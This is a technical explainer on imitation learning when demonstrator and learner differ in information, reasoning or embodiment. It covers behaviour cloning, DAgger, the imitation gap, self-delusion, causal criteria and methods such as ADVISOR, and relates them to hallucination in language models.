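# Imitation when the demonstrator's knowledge or abilities differ from the learner's

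## What imitation learning assumes about the demonstrator and the learner

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine, the learner, to act using records of how a demonstrator acted. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be another program. The approach suits tasks that are easier to do than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example. People can easily pick up a cup, but a formula that scores every possible grip is hard to write. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the field's first successes. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of five units and turned camera images into steering commands. Language models now learn to answer questions in the same way,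 by copying answers that people or stronger models have written.

Records of demonstrations show what the demonstrator did, but often leave out what the demonstrator saw, remembered or worked out along the way. The learner may lack some of that information.

### Behaviour cloning

At each step of a task an agent is in some situation, or state, $s$, and takes an action $a$. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states together with the actions that the demonstrator took in them. Behaviour cloning, the simplest and most common form of imitation learning, looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, summed over every recorded step:

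$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the demonstrator turned left and the learner's policy gave "left" a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Suppose a hundred recorded situations look identical to the learner, and the demonstrator turned left in 70 of them and right in 30. The loss is lowest when the learner gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, so behaviour cloning reproduces how often the demonstrator took each action, regardless of why.

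Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example answers, uses the same loss. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. For example, the prompt might be "Where is the Louvre?" and the answer "In Paris". If the model gives "In" a probability of 0.5, and "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "In", the loss is 0.693 + 0.223, or about 0.92. Training pushes both probabilities up. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) formalise the correspondence by treating next-token prediction as behaviour cloning in a world where an action's only effect is to add a token to the text.

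The formula includes the situation and the demonstrator's action, but not how the demonstrator arrived at that action. The loss is the same whether the person who wrote "Paris" knew the answer, looked it up or guessed.

### Two ways to measure a bad copy

The usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a demonstrator's distribution $q$ and a learner's distribution $p$ it is

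$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Swapping $q$ and $p$ gives a different number. Suppose a driver who meets an obstacle in the middle of the road nearly always swerves, to the left or to the right equally often. Suppose also that the learner can adopt only a policy that spreads its probability evenly or one that commits to the left.

| Policy | Left | Straight on | Right | KL, demonstrator first | KL, learner first |
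|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Even learner | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed learner | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The even learner scores better when the demonstrator comes first in the KL divergence ("forward" KL). The sum then weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it, so the committed learner scores badly because it almost never swerves right, which the demonstrator often does. When the learner comes first ("reverse" KL), the sum weights each action by how often the learner takes it. The committed learner then scores better, because the even learner often drives straight on, which the demonstrator hardly ever does.

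Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL, up to a constant that the learner cannot affect, so in this example it would select the policy that drives into the obstacle a third of the time. Osa and colleagues explain that, in general, when the demonstrator has several distinct habits, maximum likelihood averages over them, while minimising reverse KL selects one. Forward and reverse KL are both zero for an exact copy, so the choice between them matters only when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly.

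### Whose situations the learner trains on

Behaviour cloning trains the learner on situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the learner acts for itself, its own actions affect what it meets next, and a small mistake can lead to a situation that no recording covers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps, that bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

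The proposed remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on the demonstrator's recordings. The policy then acts, and the demonstrator gives the right action for every situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, using a human demonstrator. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because good laps are much alike and none of them shows how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator always jumped well before reaching it, so the recordings had no examples of getting unstuck until DAgger added them.

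Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic bound, which had seemed inevitable for many years. With the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only linearly with the length of the task, if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one policy at every step. They also showed that, without further assumptions, even having the demonstrator available to correct the learner cannot improve on this. They do not dispute that such corrections often help in practice.

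Language model researchers call the same distinction off-policy versus on-policy learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines off-policy learning as training on text from an outside source, and on-policy learning as training on text that the current model has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text and a stronger teacher model scores each token, usually by reverse KL. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

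In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on repairing real software bugs, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student solved 11.2% of the tasks before training, 22.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts, and 23.4% after on-policy distillation. It solved 27.3% after training with a version of DAgger in which teacher and student alternate at random within a task and the teacher labels every turn. Li and colleagues also measured reverse KL in situations the student had reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose gradually to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

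Reinforcement learning trains the learner with a reward instead of the demonstrator's actions. The learner acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The learner can therefore reach behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and its score depends on the results of its own actions.

DAgger trains the learner on situations that its own actions lead to, but it does not supply information or abilities the learner lacks. Ross and colleagues' guarantee includes the error of the best policy available to the learner, measured in the situations visited during training. Further rounds of correction cannot bring the result below that error. If the right action depends on something the learner cannot detect, the learner will be unable to follow the demonstrator even if the demonstrator labels every situation correctly.

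### The assumption, and four ways it fails

Theorists call the missing condition realizability, the assumption that the set of policies the learner can represent includes the demonstrator's policy. This means the learner must have the demonstrator's observations and knowledge, and be able to make the same inferences and physically perform the same actions. The linear result of Foster and colleagues depends on this assumption.

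Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens when the learner can represent a policy very close to the demonstrator's, but not an exact match. Maximum likelihood can then select a policy whose error (a squared distance between distributions over whole sequences) is larger than the closest policy's by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Every other loss that is summed token by token also has at least this factor in the worst case. They say likely sources of the mismatch include missing observations and training a weak student on a powerful teacher.

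The demonstrator may see more than the learner. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not pick up; the robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there. Driving simulators produce this mismatch on a large scale. In the widely used CARLA simulator, the demonstrator is usually a program that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator, while the learner has to rely on cameras and other sensors. When the program brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording pairs an apparently empty road with a braking action. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) stopped the program from reacting to road users outside the learner's view and made it more cautious where the learner's perception is poor. On long routes, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, though the program itself drove no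 better than before. The imitation gap is the shortfall that remains even when a learner with less information copies the demonstrator as well as it can.

The learner may also lack knowledge that the demonstrator has, which a better camera does not supply. Suppose an employee who has read her company's travel rules writes example answers to questions about them, and a language model trains on those answers. Thinking Machines points out that a pre-trained model, however large, has seen none of a company's internal documents and can only guess at their contents. The loss still rewards the model for stating a specific figure as if it had checked, and experiments link this kind of training to hallucination, the statement of falsehoods as fact.

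In other cases the demonstrator reasons better than the learner. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic reads "47 × 86" and writes "4,042". The question contains all the information needed to work out the answer, but a learner that cannot do the multiplication in one step has to memorise the result or produce a plausible number. Longer solutions raise the same difficulty. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that fitting expert reasoning word by word can lead to memorisation or superficial imitation, especially in small models that cannot easily reproduce the expert's format.

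Finally, the demonstrator may have a different body from the learner's. A person turns a key with a thumb and two fingers, while the robot has a gripper with two flat jaws. Osa and colleagues note that motion captured from a human may be impossible for even a humanoid robot, so someone has to adapt it first. Unlike in the other three cases, the recording also lacks actions that the learner could copy. Motion capture records where the limbs went but not the commands that would move the robot's joints along the same path, so the loss $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ cannot be computed until someone supplies $a$.

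Each of these differences can also favor the learner. A robot may record its surroundings more precisely and more often than a person can, and a person who guides its arm by hand may give a poor demonstration because they can't see what the robot sees. A language model may have been trained on far more text than the people who write its training answers have read. When one of them writes "I don't know", training on that reply makes it more likely even if the model has learned the answer. A model that can add long columns of numbers without error will learn to make the mistakes of a clerk who can't, and a robot whose wrist can spin freely will learn to stop and re-grip a screwdriver every half turn, as a person must. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. The demonstrator and the learner can also each have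 an advantage over the other. A doctor who writes medical answers for a language model knows her own patients, whose records the model doesn't have, but has read only a small part of the research literature the model was trained on.

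## Copying a demonstrator who has more information

When a demonstrator acts on something the learner cannot see, the learner copies the demonstrator's average behavior across situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose a driving program brakes for a pedestrian the learner cannot see in 2 out of every 100 moments that look to the learner like an empty road. The learner will brake with probability 0.02 in all of them, so it will sometimes brake when the road is empty, and when there is a pedestrian it will drive on 98 times out of 100.

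### The averaging result

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general form of this. Let $s$ be the full situation, including any privileged information (information that the demonstrator uses and the learner will not have when it acts). Let $o = f(s)$ be the learner's view, the part of the situation that it sees. The learner has to give the same probabilities in any two situations that share a view. Now group the training situations by view. Within one group the learner's probabilities are constant and only the demonstrator's vary, so the expected loss for the group is

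$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o), \quad \text{where} \quad \bar\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teach}}(a \mid S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big]$$

This loss is the forward KL divergence from $\bar\pi$ to $\pi$ plus a constant (the entropy of $\bar\pi$), so the best imitator is

$$\pi_{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teach}}(S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big]$$

The learner copies the demonstrator's average behaviour over every situation consistent with the learner's view, weighted by how often each occurs in training. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any policy that depends only on its view. More recordings or a larger network can only bring the learner closer to this average. The imitation gap is the difference between this average and the demonstrator's actual policy.

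An average of good actions can be a very bad policy, as Weihs and colleagues show with a game called Poisoned Doors. An agent faces four doors. The first has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides 2 points, and the other two cost 2 points each. An agent that doesn't know which door is which should learn the code by trial and error and take the 1 point every time. The demonstrator knows where the 2 points are and always opens that door. From the learner's point of view, the demonstrator opens each of the three unlocked doors a third of the time, so a perfect imitator picks one of them at random and earns on average

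$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The demonstrator never touches the lock, so the recordings contain nothing about the safe option. When Weihs and colleagues ran the game with a ten-digit code, pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the prediction. They reported the best of ten training configurations, which would push the score up a little. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code among 59,049 possibilities. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning in the usual ways gave −0.17. An agent that starts by imitating has to unlearn its habit of opening the unlocked doors and then find the code by luck. Only their method, ADVISOR, reached 1. It gives imitation less weight wherever the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's choice.

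The other example, 1D-Lighthouse, has no penalties, so the imitator only wastes time. The agent starts in the middle of a strip of squares numbered from −4 to 4. The goal is at one end, and the agent can see only one square to either side. The demonstrator knows which end is right and walks there in 4 steps. An agent without that knowledge should pick a direction and stick to it until the end comes into view, then turn round if the goal isn't there. That takes 7 steps on average. If the training situations cover all positions evenly, the demonstrator's advice in any square far from the ends is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. The imitator therefore moves left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end, and needs 13 steps on average. On a strip from −20 to 20, the demonstrator takes 20 steps, the sensible searcher 39 and the imitator 381. The imitator's figure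 grows fastest because the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance.

Weihs and colleagues also varied how much farther the teacher could see than the learner in a two-dimensional version. Learners came close to the best possible policy when the teacher saw only as far as they did, but were much slower when it saw even slightly farther. The largest gaps did not always give the worst results.

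Meher, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on a much larger scale in *Racing the Clock*. They trained a vision-language model to steer a simulated robot through scanned homes and find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it could within a limited number of steps. One demonstrator knew where every object was, while the other had to enter each room to find out what was in it.

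| Objects found (%) | 150 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing demonstrator | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Searching demonstrator | 45.7 | 91.6 | 98.0 |
| Model before this training | 28.3 | 35.5 | 44.8 |
| Model trained on the all-knowing demonstrator | 28.3 | 45.0 | 65.5 |
| Model trained on the searching demonstrator | 31.6 | 58.0 | 72.7 |

The all-knowing demonstrator performed better than the other demonstrator at every budget, but the model trained on its demonstrations performed worse. At 150 steps, where its knowledge helped it most, its demonstrations did not improve the model. The difference between the two trained models at 150 steps is well within the margin of error, but the 13-point difference at 400 steps is harder to attribute to chance. Meher and colleagues name averaging as one possible explanation but do not claim to have isolated it, since the two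 demonstrators also planned in different units (single objects or whole rooms) and moved differently.

### Guessing the missing fact

The average can also be read as a guess, which makes it easier to see why imitation causes trouble in language models. Let $h$ be the fact that the demonstrator knows and the learner doesn't, and let $x$ be what the demonstrator does. The learner's prediction of $x$ is

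$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

One way to sample from $P(x)$ is to draw a value of $h$ from the learner's own beliefs and then draw $x$ from $P(x \mid h)$, the demonstrator's behaviour once she has observed $h$. So a learner that imitates perfectly behaves as if it had picked a value for the missing fact at random and then acted as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

Consider again the employee who has read her company's travel rules and writes example answers for a language model. Someone asks for the nightly hotel limit. She always knows it and always answers. The model has never seen the rules, and gives €150 a probability of 0.4, and €180 and €200 a probability of 0.3 each. Assume that these beliefs are well calibrated, so that the limit really is €150 in 40% of such cases. The model says "€150" 40% of the time, "€180" 30% of the time and "€200" 30% of the time, and its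 chance of being right is

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$$

Suppose each answer scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is "I don't know". The employee scores 1 on average, and the imitator scores 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32. A model that always gave its most likely answer would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Abstaining would be better still, with a score of 0, because an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. But the imitator never abstains, because it copies an employee who always answers.

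Imitation lowers the model's average score even when the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Always choosing the most likely answer would score 0.6 on average. The imitator instead chooses each answer with the probability it assigns to it, so it scores 0.32 on average.

In one sense the model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives "€150" a probability of 0.4 and the employee would have written "€150" 40% of the time. Someone who asked the same question twenty times would notice the answers changing. But a person who asks once gets a single figure in the employee's assured tone, with no sign that it was sampled from three possibilities. This is hallucination in the sense of making up a fact without the information needed to determine it.

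The same reasoning applies to asking for help. A demonstrator who already has the information she needs rarely asks questions, so a learner that copies her asks just as rarely, however little it knows. (A learner that knows more than the demonstrator gathers information it doesn't need.) Much of what people rely on in a conversation is unstated and hard to list, so it is difficult for the people who build the training set to put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, though in principle they could. If they leave something out, the learner guesses at it and carries on without reporting an error.

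A gap in computation harms imitation in the same way as a gap in information. Suppose the demonstrator who can work out 47 × 86 in her head and the learner both have a calculator, and using it deducts 0.1 points. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. If she is right 99% of the time unaided, she averages 0.99 without the calculator and at most 0.9 with it, so she doesn't use it. A learner that is right 30% of the time unaided should use it on every question and earn 0.9. If it copies her, it averages 0.3. The learner saw the whole question but could not tell what follows from it, which theorists call logical uncertainty. The averaging result doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes a learner that can represent any policy based on its view. But if the learner cannot tell apart questions that the demonstrator can, it will average over them in much the same way.

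A language model that learns from another language model can also have less information than its teacher. *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, a 2026 paper on distillation, examines teachers that see a worked solution while the student sees only the question. It warns that training the student to match targets produced with the solution in view can push it towards shortcuts instead of step-by-step reasoning.

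### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The examples so far involved single decisions, but a stranger problem arises when the learner takes several actions in a row and remembers them. Suppose the learner on the strip with the goal at one end is now trained only on recordings of the demonstrator's own walks. In those recordings, the demonstrator's first step is to the right only when the goal is on the right, and it then always keeps going right. The learner picks its first direction at random, with equal chances of left and right, and then keeps going the same way, because in its training data a walker who has stepped right always steps right again. Half the time it reaches the end without the goal, which never happens in the recordings.

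Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model trained on her choices and their results, without the location, correctly learns that each box gets opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds a prize. As a prediction about her, this is right. If she opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. But when the model picks box 1 itself, by chance, the same calculation gives the same conclusion:

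$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = 1$$

The model now predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it has picked, although its real chance is one half.

The error lies in treating an action as an observation. Seeing a colleague leave with an umbrella is evidence of rain, because she may have looked outside. Picking up an umbrella yourself without looking is no evidence at all. Statisticians call the first kind of update conditioning and the second intervening, and write an intervention as $\text{do}(\cdot)$. An intervention cuts the link between an action and its usual causes, so the action can change what happens next but reveals nothing about what was already the case:

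$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{do}(\text{opens 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a longer task, the delusion can persist despite repeated evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues modelled a gambler facing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the learner plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the learner also counts its own choice as the demonstrator's, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. The two factors multiply to 2, so playing machine 3 and losing doubles the odds that it is the best.

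In three sample runs of 20 plays each, the learner that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best machine in one. In another run it played machine 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried the best machine. The learner that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines early, and by the end of each run was playing the best one almost every time.

Language models face the same problem, because the people who wrote their training text knew things that the text doesn't mention. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text that the model continues. In human writing, a sentence naming the author is good evidence of who wrote the paper, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written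 it. They stress that a larger model with more data of the same kind would not avoid this, because the model's predictions about its training data are already correct.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that closely resembles DAgger, in which a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact corrects the learner at each step. The learner's own actions stay in the history, and across many histories they are unrelated to the hidden fact, so the learner stops inferring the fact from them. The procedure cannot run on recordings alone, because once the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, nobody knows what would have happened next. A recording of someone else taking that action can't reliably fill the gap, since it may come from a case with a different hidden fact.

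Douglas and colleagues found another solution that needs no demonstrator, retraining the model on its own actions and their outcomes. Their example is a stock trader with inside knowledge who always makes a profit. A model of this trader buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. Once its training data include its own trades, many of them followed by losses, it stops making that prediction. The outcomes are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on its own text, with nothing to check it against, will confirm the model's delusions.

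### When copying still works

Imitation can succeed even when the learner lacks information that the demonstrator has. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses causal diagrams to work out when this missing information makes imitation fail. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

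One example is a driving policy trained on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail lights, which the drivers used. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the right acceleration depends on both the position and the tail light of the car ahead, and the light is on half the time whatever the position. The drivers always act correctly and score 1. A policy that accelerates exactly as often as they do at each position scores 0.5. No policy based on position alone could score higher, whereas in Poisoned Doors a better policy existed but imitation did not find it.

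Copying fails here because the tail light is a common cause hidden from the learner. It influences both what the driver does and how well that action turns out. If it influenced only the driver's action, copying would be safe. For example, drivers might choose between two equally good lanes according to what is on the radio. A learner that can't hear the radio would choose at random, picking each lane as often as the drivers did, and would do just as well.

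Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test, the π-backdoor criterion. The test uses the diagram with every arrow out of the action deleted, so any remaining connection between the action and the result must run through the action's causes. It requires a set $Z$ of things the learner can see which, once their values are known, blocks every such connection. If such a set exists, a learner that copies the demonstrator's behaviour given $Z$, $P(x \mid z)$, will match her average result. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, though the particular numbers in the data sometimes still allow it. Plain behaviour cloning passes the test when the learner sees everything the demonstrator used and no other hidden cause affects her action.

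The criterion also implies that a learner can do better by ignoring some of what it sees. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass, and wind disturbs both the compass readings and the robot's progress. During training, the readings are correlated with the demonstrator's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to steer by them and then turns into walls when the wind changes. Such imitators almost never reached the goal. Two new methods, which left out the compass and relied on position, joint angles and speed, averaged about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate over a range of such tasks. Leaving out the compass was not enough, since behaviour cloning without it managed only 71% in a large maze, because small errors built up until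 the robot strayed from the recorded routes. Choosing what to leave out also required knowing the causal diagram, which the researchers had because they built the simulation, but which nobody has for human conversation.

Sometimes the learner can work out the missing fact during the task. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied tasks where the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode and feedback gradually reveals it. They proved that if the learner can also recover from its early mistakes, methods that train it on the situations its own actions lead to, such as DAgger, will eventually match the demonstrator's average performance. Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. In their version of the five slot machines, with noisy feedback after every play, the DAgger-like learner eventually matched the demonstrator wherever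 the feedback carried any information. The cloned learner did so at some noise settings but failed at others very close to them. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice, so it was still right only one time in five after 2,000 plays.

This accounts for an old puzzle in robotics. Engineers who gave driving systems a memory, the natural remedy for missing information, repeatedly found that the car just continued its last steering or braking action. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this problem with a simulated runner that has to reach a target speed. The demonstrator knows the target, while the learner knows only whether it is running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five steps to the learner's input made the cloned policy worse, but caused no sharp drop in performance under DAgger.

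DAgger removes the delusion but not the averaging. On the strip with the goal at one end, the demonstrator's corrections train the learner not to treat its own past steps as evidence of where the goal is. The learner then goes back to choosing between the two directions with equal probability at every step, and takes 13 steps instead of 7. The best policy is to walk to one end and look, but a demonstrator who knows where the goal is never recommends it. Likewise, the demonstrator in Poisoned Doors would never suggest the lock. *RAIL* (2026) reports the same limit in its experiments, where DAgger improved on behaviour cloning but querying the same privileged teacher did not resolve the information mismatch.

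### Measurements in driving

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, tried to measure the imitation gap with human demonstrators. They began with a maze in which the demonstrator always sees the goal and the learner sees only its immediate surroundings. The learner never learned the exploration it needed and stayed well below the best score possible with its limited view. When the demonstrator had the same limited view, behaviour cloning reached that score quickly. The learner's view was the same in both cases, so the shortfall must come from the demonstrator's extra information.

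For driving, they used about 150,000 nine-second recorded scenes of real traffic from the driverless-car company Waymo. They trained policies to copy the human driver while restricting or blurring what the policy could see. For a second set of policies, they used reinforcement learning to add a small penalty for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of about 44,000 test scenes in which the policy collided at least once, and the percentage in which it left the road at least once.

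| What the learner sees | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalty | Off the road, cloning alone | Off the road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Its own position with 3 m of noise | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| Other vehicles, each missing 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| A circle of 6 m | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
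| A circle of 4 m | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| A 120° cone of 4 m | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

With cloning alone, collisions rose from 22.24% with the full view to 25.16% with the narrowest, a modest increase for a car that can see only four metres ahead. Cars with a circular view left the road less often than cars with the full view. Some of the increase in collisions would occur without any imitation gap, because driving with a restricted view is harder however one learns it. In the maze, Grislain and colleagues could separate the two effects by comparing the learner with the best policy for its view, but nobody knows what that policy is for real traffic.

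They argue instead that the penalty shows that cloning missed a better policy. The penalty did lower both rates for every view, but it lowered collisions by 1.07 points with the full view and by only 0.05 with the four-metre circle, where one would expect the gap to matter more. It also trained the car on situations that its own driving led to, which tends to help even when learner and demonstrator see the same things. The most direct sign of a gap is how the cars drove. The human drivers saw hazards from far off and braked smoothly, while cars trained with the penalty braked hard when a vehicle or the edge of the road came into view. Hard braking suits a driver who can't see far, but the human drivers had little reason to demonstrate it.

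## Teachers and demonstrators adjusted to what the learner can see

Giving the learner the missing information would close the imitation gap, but this is often impossible. For example, a camera cannot see through a van. The methods below leave the learner's view unchanged and adjust how much the learner relies on its teacher, how the teacher behaves, or what a human demonstrator sees.

### Imitating only where the learner can

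ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues used to solve Poisoned Doors, tests whether the teacher's choice in a given situation depends on information hidden from the learner. The test uses a policy that has the learner's view and was trained only by imitation. If that policy can predict the teacher's choice, the choice does not depend on hidden information, and the learner should copy it. Otherwise, the learner should ignore the teacher and learn from the reward.

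ADVISOR needs a reward, an environment to practise in, and a teacher that can give advice in any situation. It trains two policies, usually as two outputs of one neural network. The auxiliary policy only imitates. The main policy is the one that acts. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The main policy acts for a fixed number of steps, and the program records what it saw and what reward it got.
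2. The teacher and the auxiliary policy each give their action probabilities for every situation the main policy reached.
3. The program compares the two and gives each situation $s$ a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1.
4. The auxiliary policy takes a training step on the imitation loss, and the main policy takes one on a weighted mixture of the imitation loss and the reinforcement learning loss.

In symbols, the main policy minimises

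$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\big], \quad w(s) = e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teach}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aux}})}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. If the teacher is certain of its action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability $p$, the weight is $p^\alpha$. In Poisoned Doors the auxiliary policy can do no better than $p = 1/3$, so with $\alpha = 4$ the weight is 1/81 and the learner learns almost entirely from reward. With the same $\alpha$, when $p = 0.99$ the weight is 0.96 and the learner mostly copies the teacher.

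The learner can therefore alternate between copying and trial and error from one step to the next. In one test task that requires this, the learner has to cross a grid of lava rivers in the dark, but it can turn on the lights with a switch. The teacher knows the map, so it walks straight to the goal and never touches the switch. The learner has to find the switch by trial and error and then copy the teacher's route. Imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and the usual combinations of the two all scored 0 out of a possible 1, while ADVISOR scored 0.80.

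The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. When the agent had to reach a given point in a scanned home, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. When the agent had to find a given kind of object, ADVISOR was well ahead of reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.1%) but slightly behind at the end (29.9% against 31.6%).

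In the two-dimensional version of 1D-Lighthouse, ADVISOR greatly reduced the harm from a teacher that could see farther than the learner. It also helped when their views were identical, coming within 5% of the best possible result in every run. Behaviour cloning did so in as few as 52% of runs, depending on how far the agent could see, and DAgger in as few as 8%. Weihs and colleagues suspect that the reward made the learner explore early and so reach situations where imitation is easier.

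If the teacher uses hidden information nearly everywhere, $w$ is close to 0 nearly everywhere, and ADVISOR turns into ordinary reinforcement learning. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization Under Partial Observability*, observed this with a simulated four-legged robot. ADVISOR worked well when the learner could see everything the teacher could, but when part of the robot's state was hidden, it did no better than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

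### Replacing the reward with assumptions

People often use imitation because they can't write down a reward, but ADVISOR requires one. The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) requires prior assumptions instead of a reward signal.

In their example, opening one door reveals gold and earns 10 points, while opening the other reveals a tiger and loses 100. The agent can listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is, so she never listens. An imitator opens a door at random and averages −45. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens first scores 9 (ignoring the small discount for delay).

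The method tries to work out what the demonstrator wanted, in three phases. First, it infers a reward function that would explain the recordings, taking into account that the demonstrator knew which door hid the tiger. Ignoring her knowledge can lead to inferring the wrong goal. Second, the designer specifies which situations are for gathering information and roughly how large a penalty they carry, because the recordings cannot contain this. Third, the agent practises in a simulator that places the tiger at random, and learns the policy that earns the highest average reward when it doesn't know where the tiger is.

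The assumed cost need not be accurate. With perfect hearing, listening beats guessing at any cost below 55 points, because $10 - 55 = -45$, the expected reward from guessing. In the experiments, hearing was imperfect, and the agent listened more and found the gold more often as the assumed cost fell. When the prior made listening as rewarding as the gold, the agent sometimes listened forever. In a larger gridworld, a middle range of assumed costs gave about the same results as a hand-written reward. The reward inferred from the demonstrations alone produced an agent that picked its first door at random.

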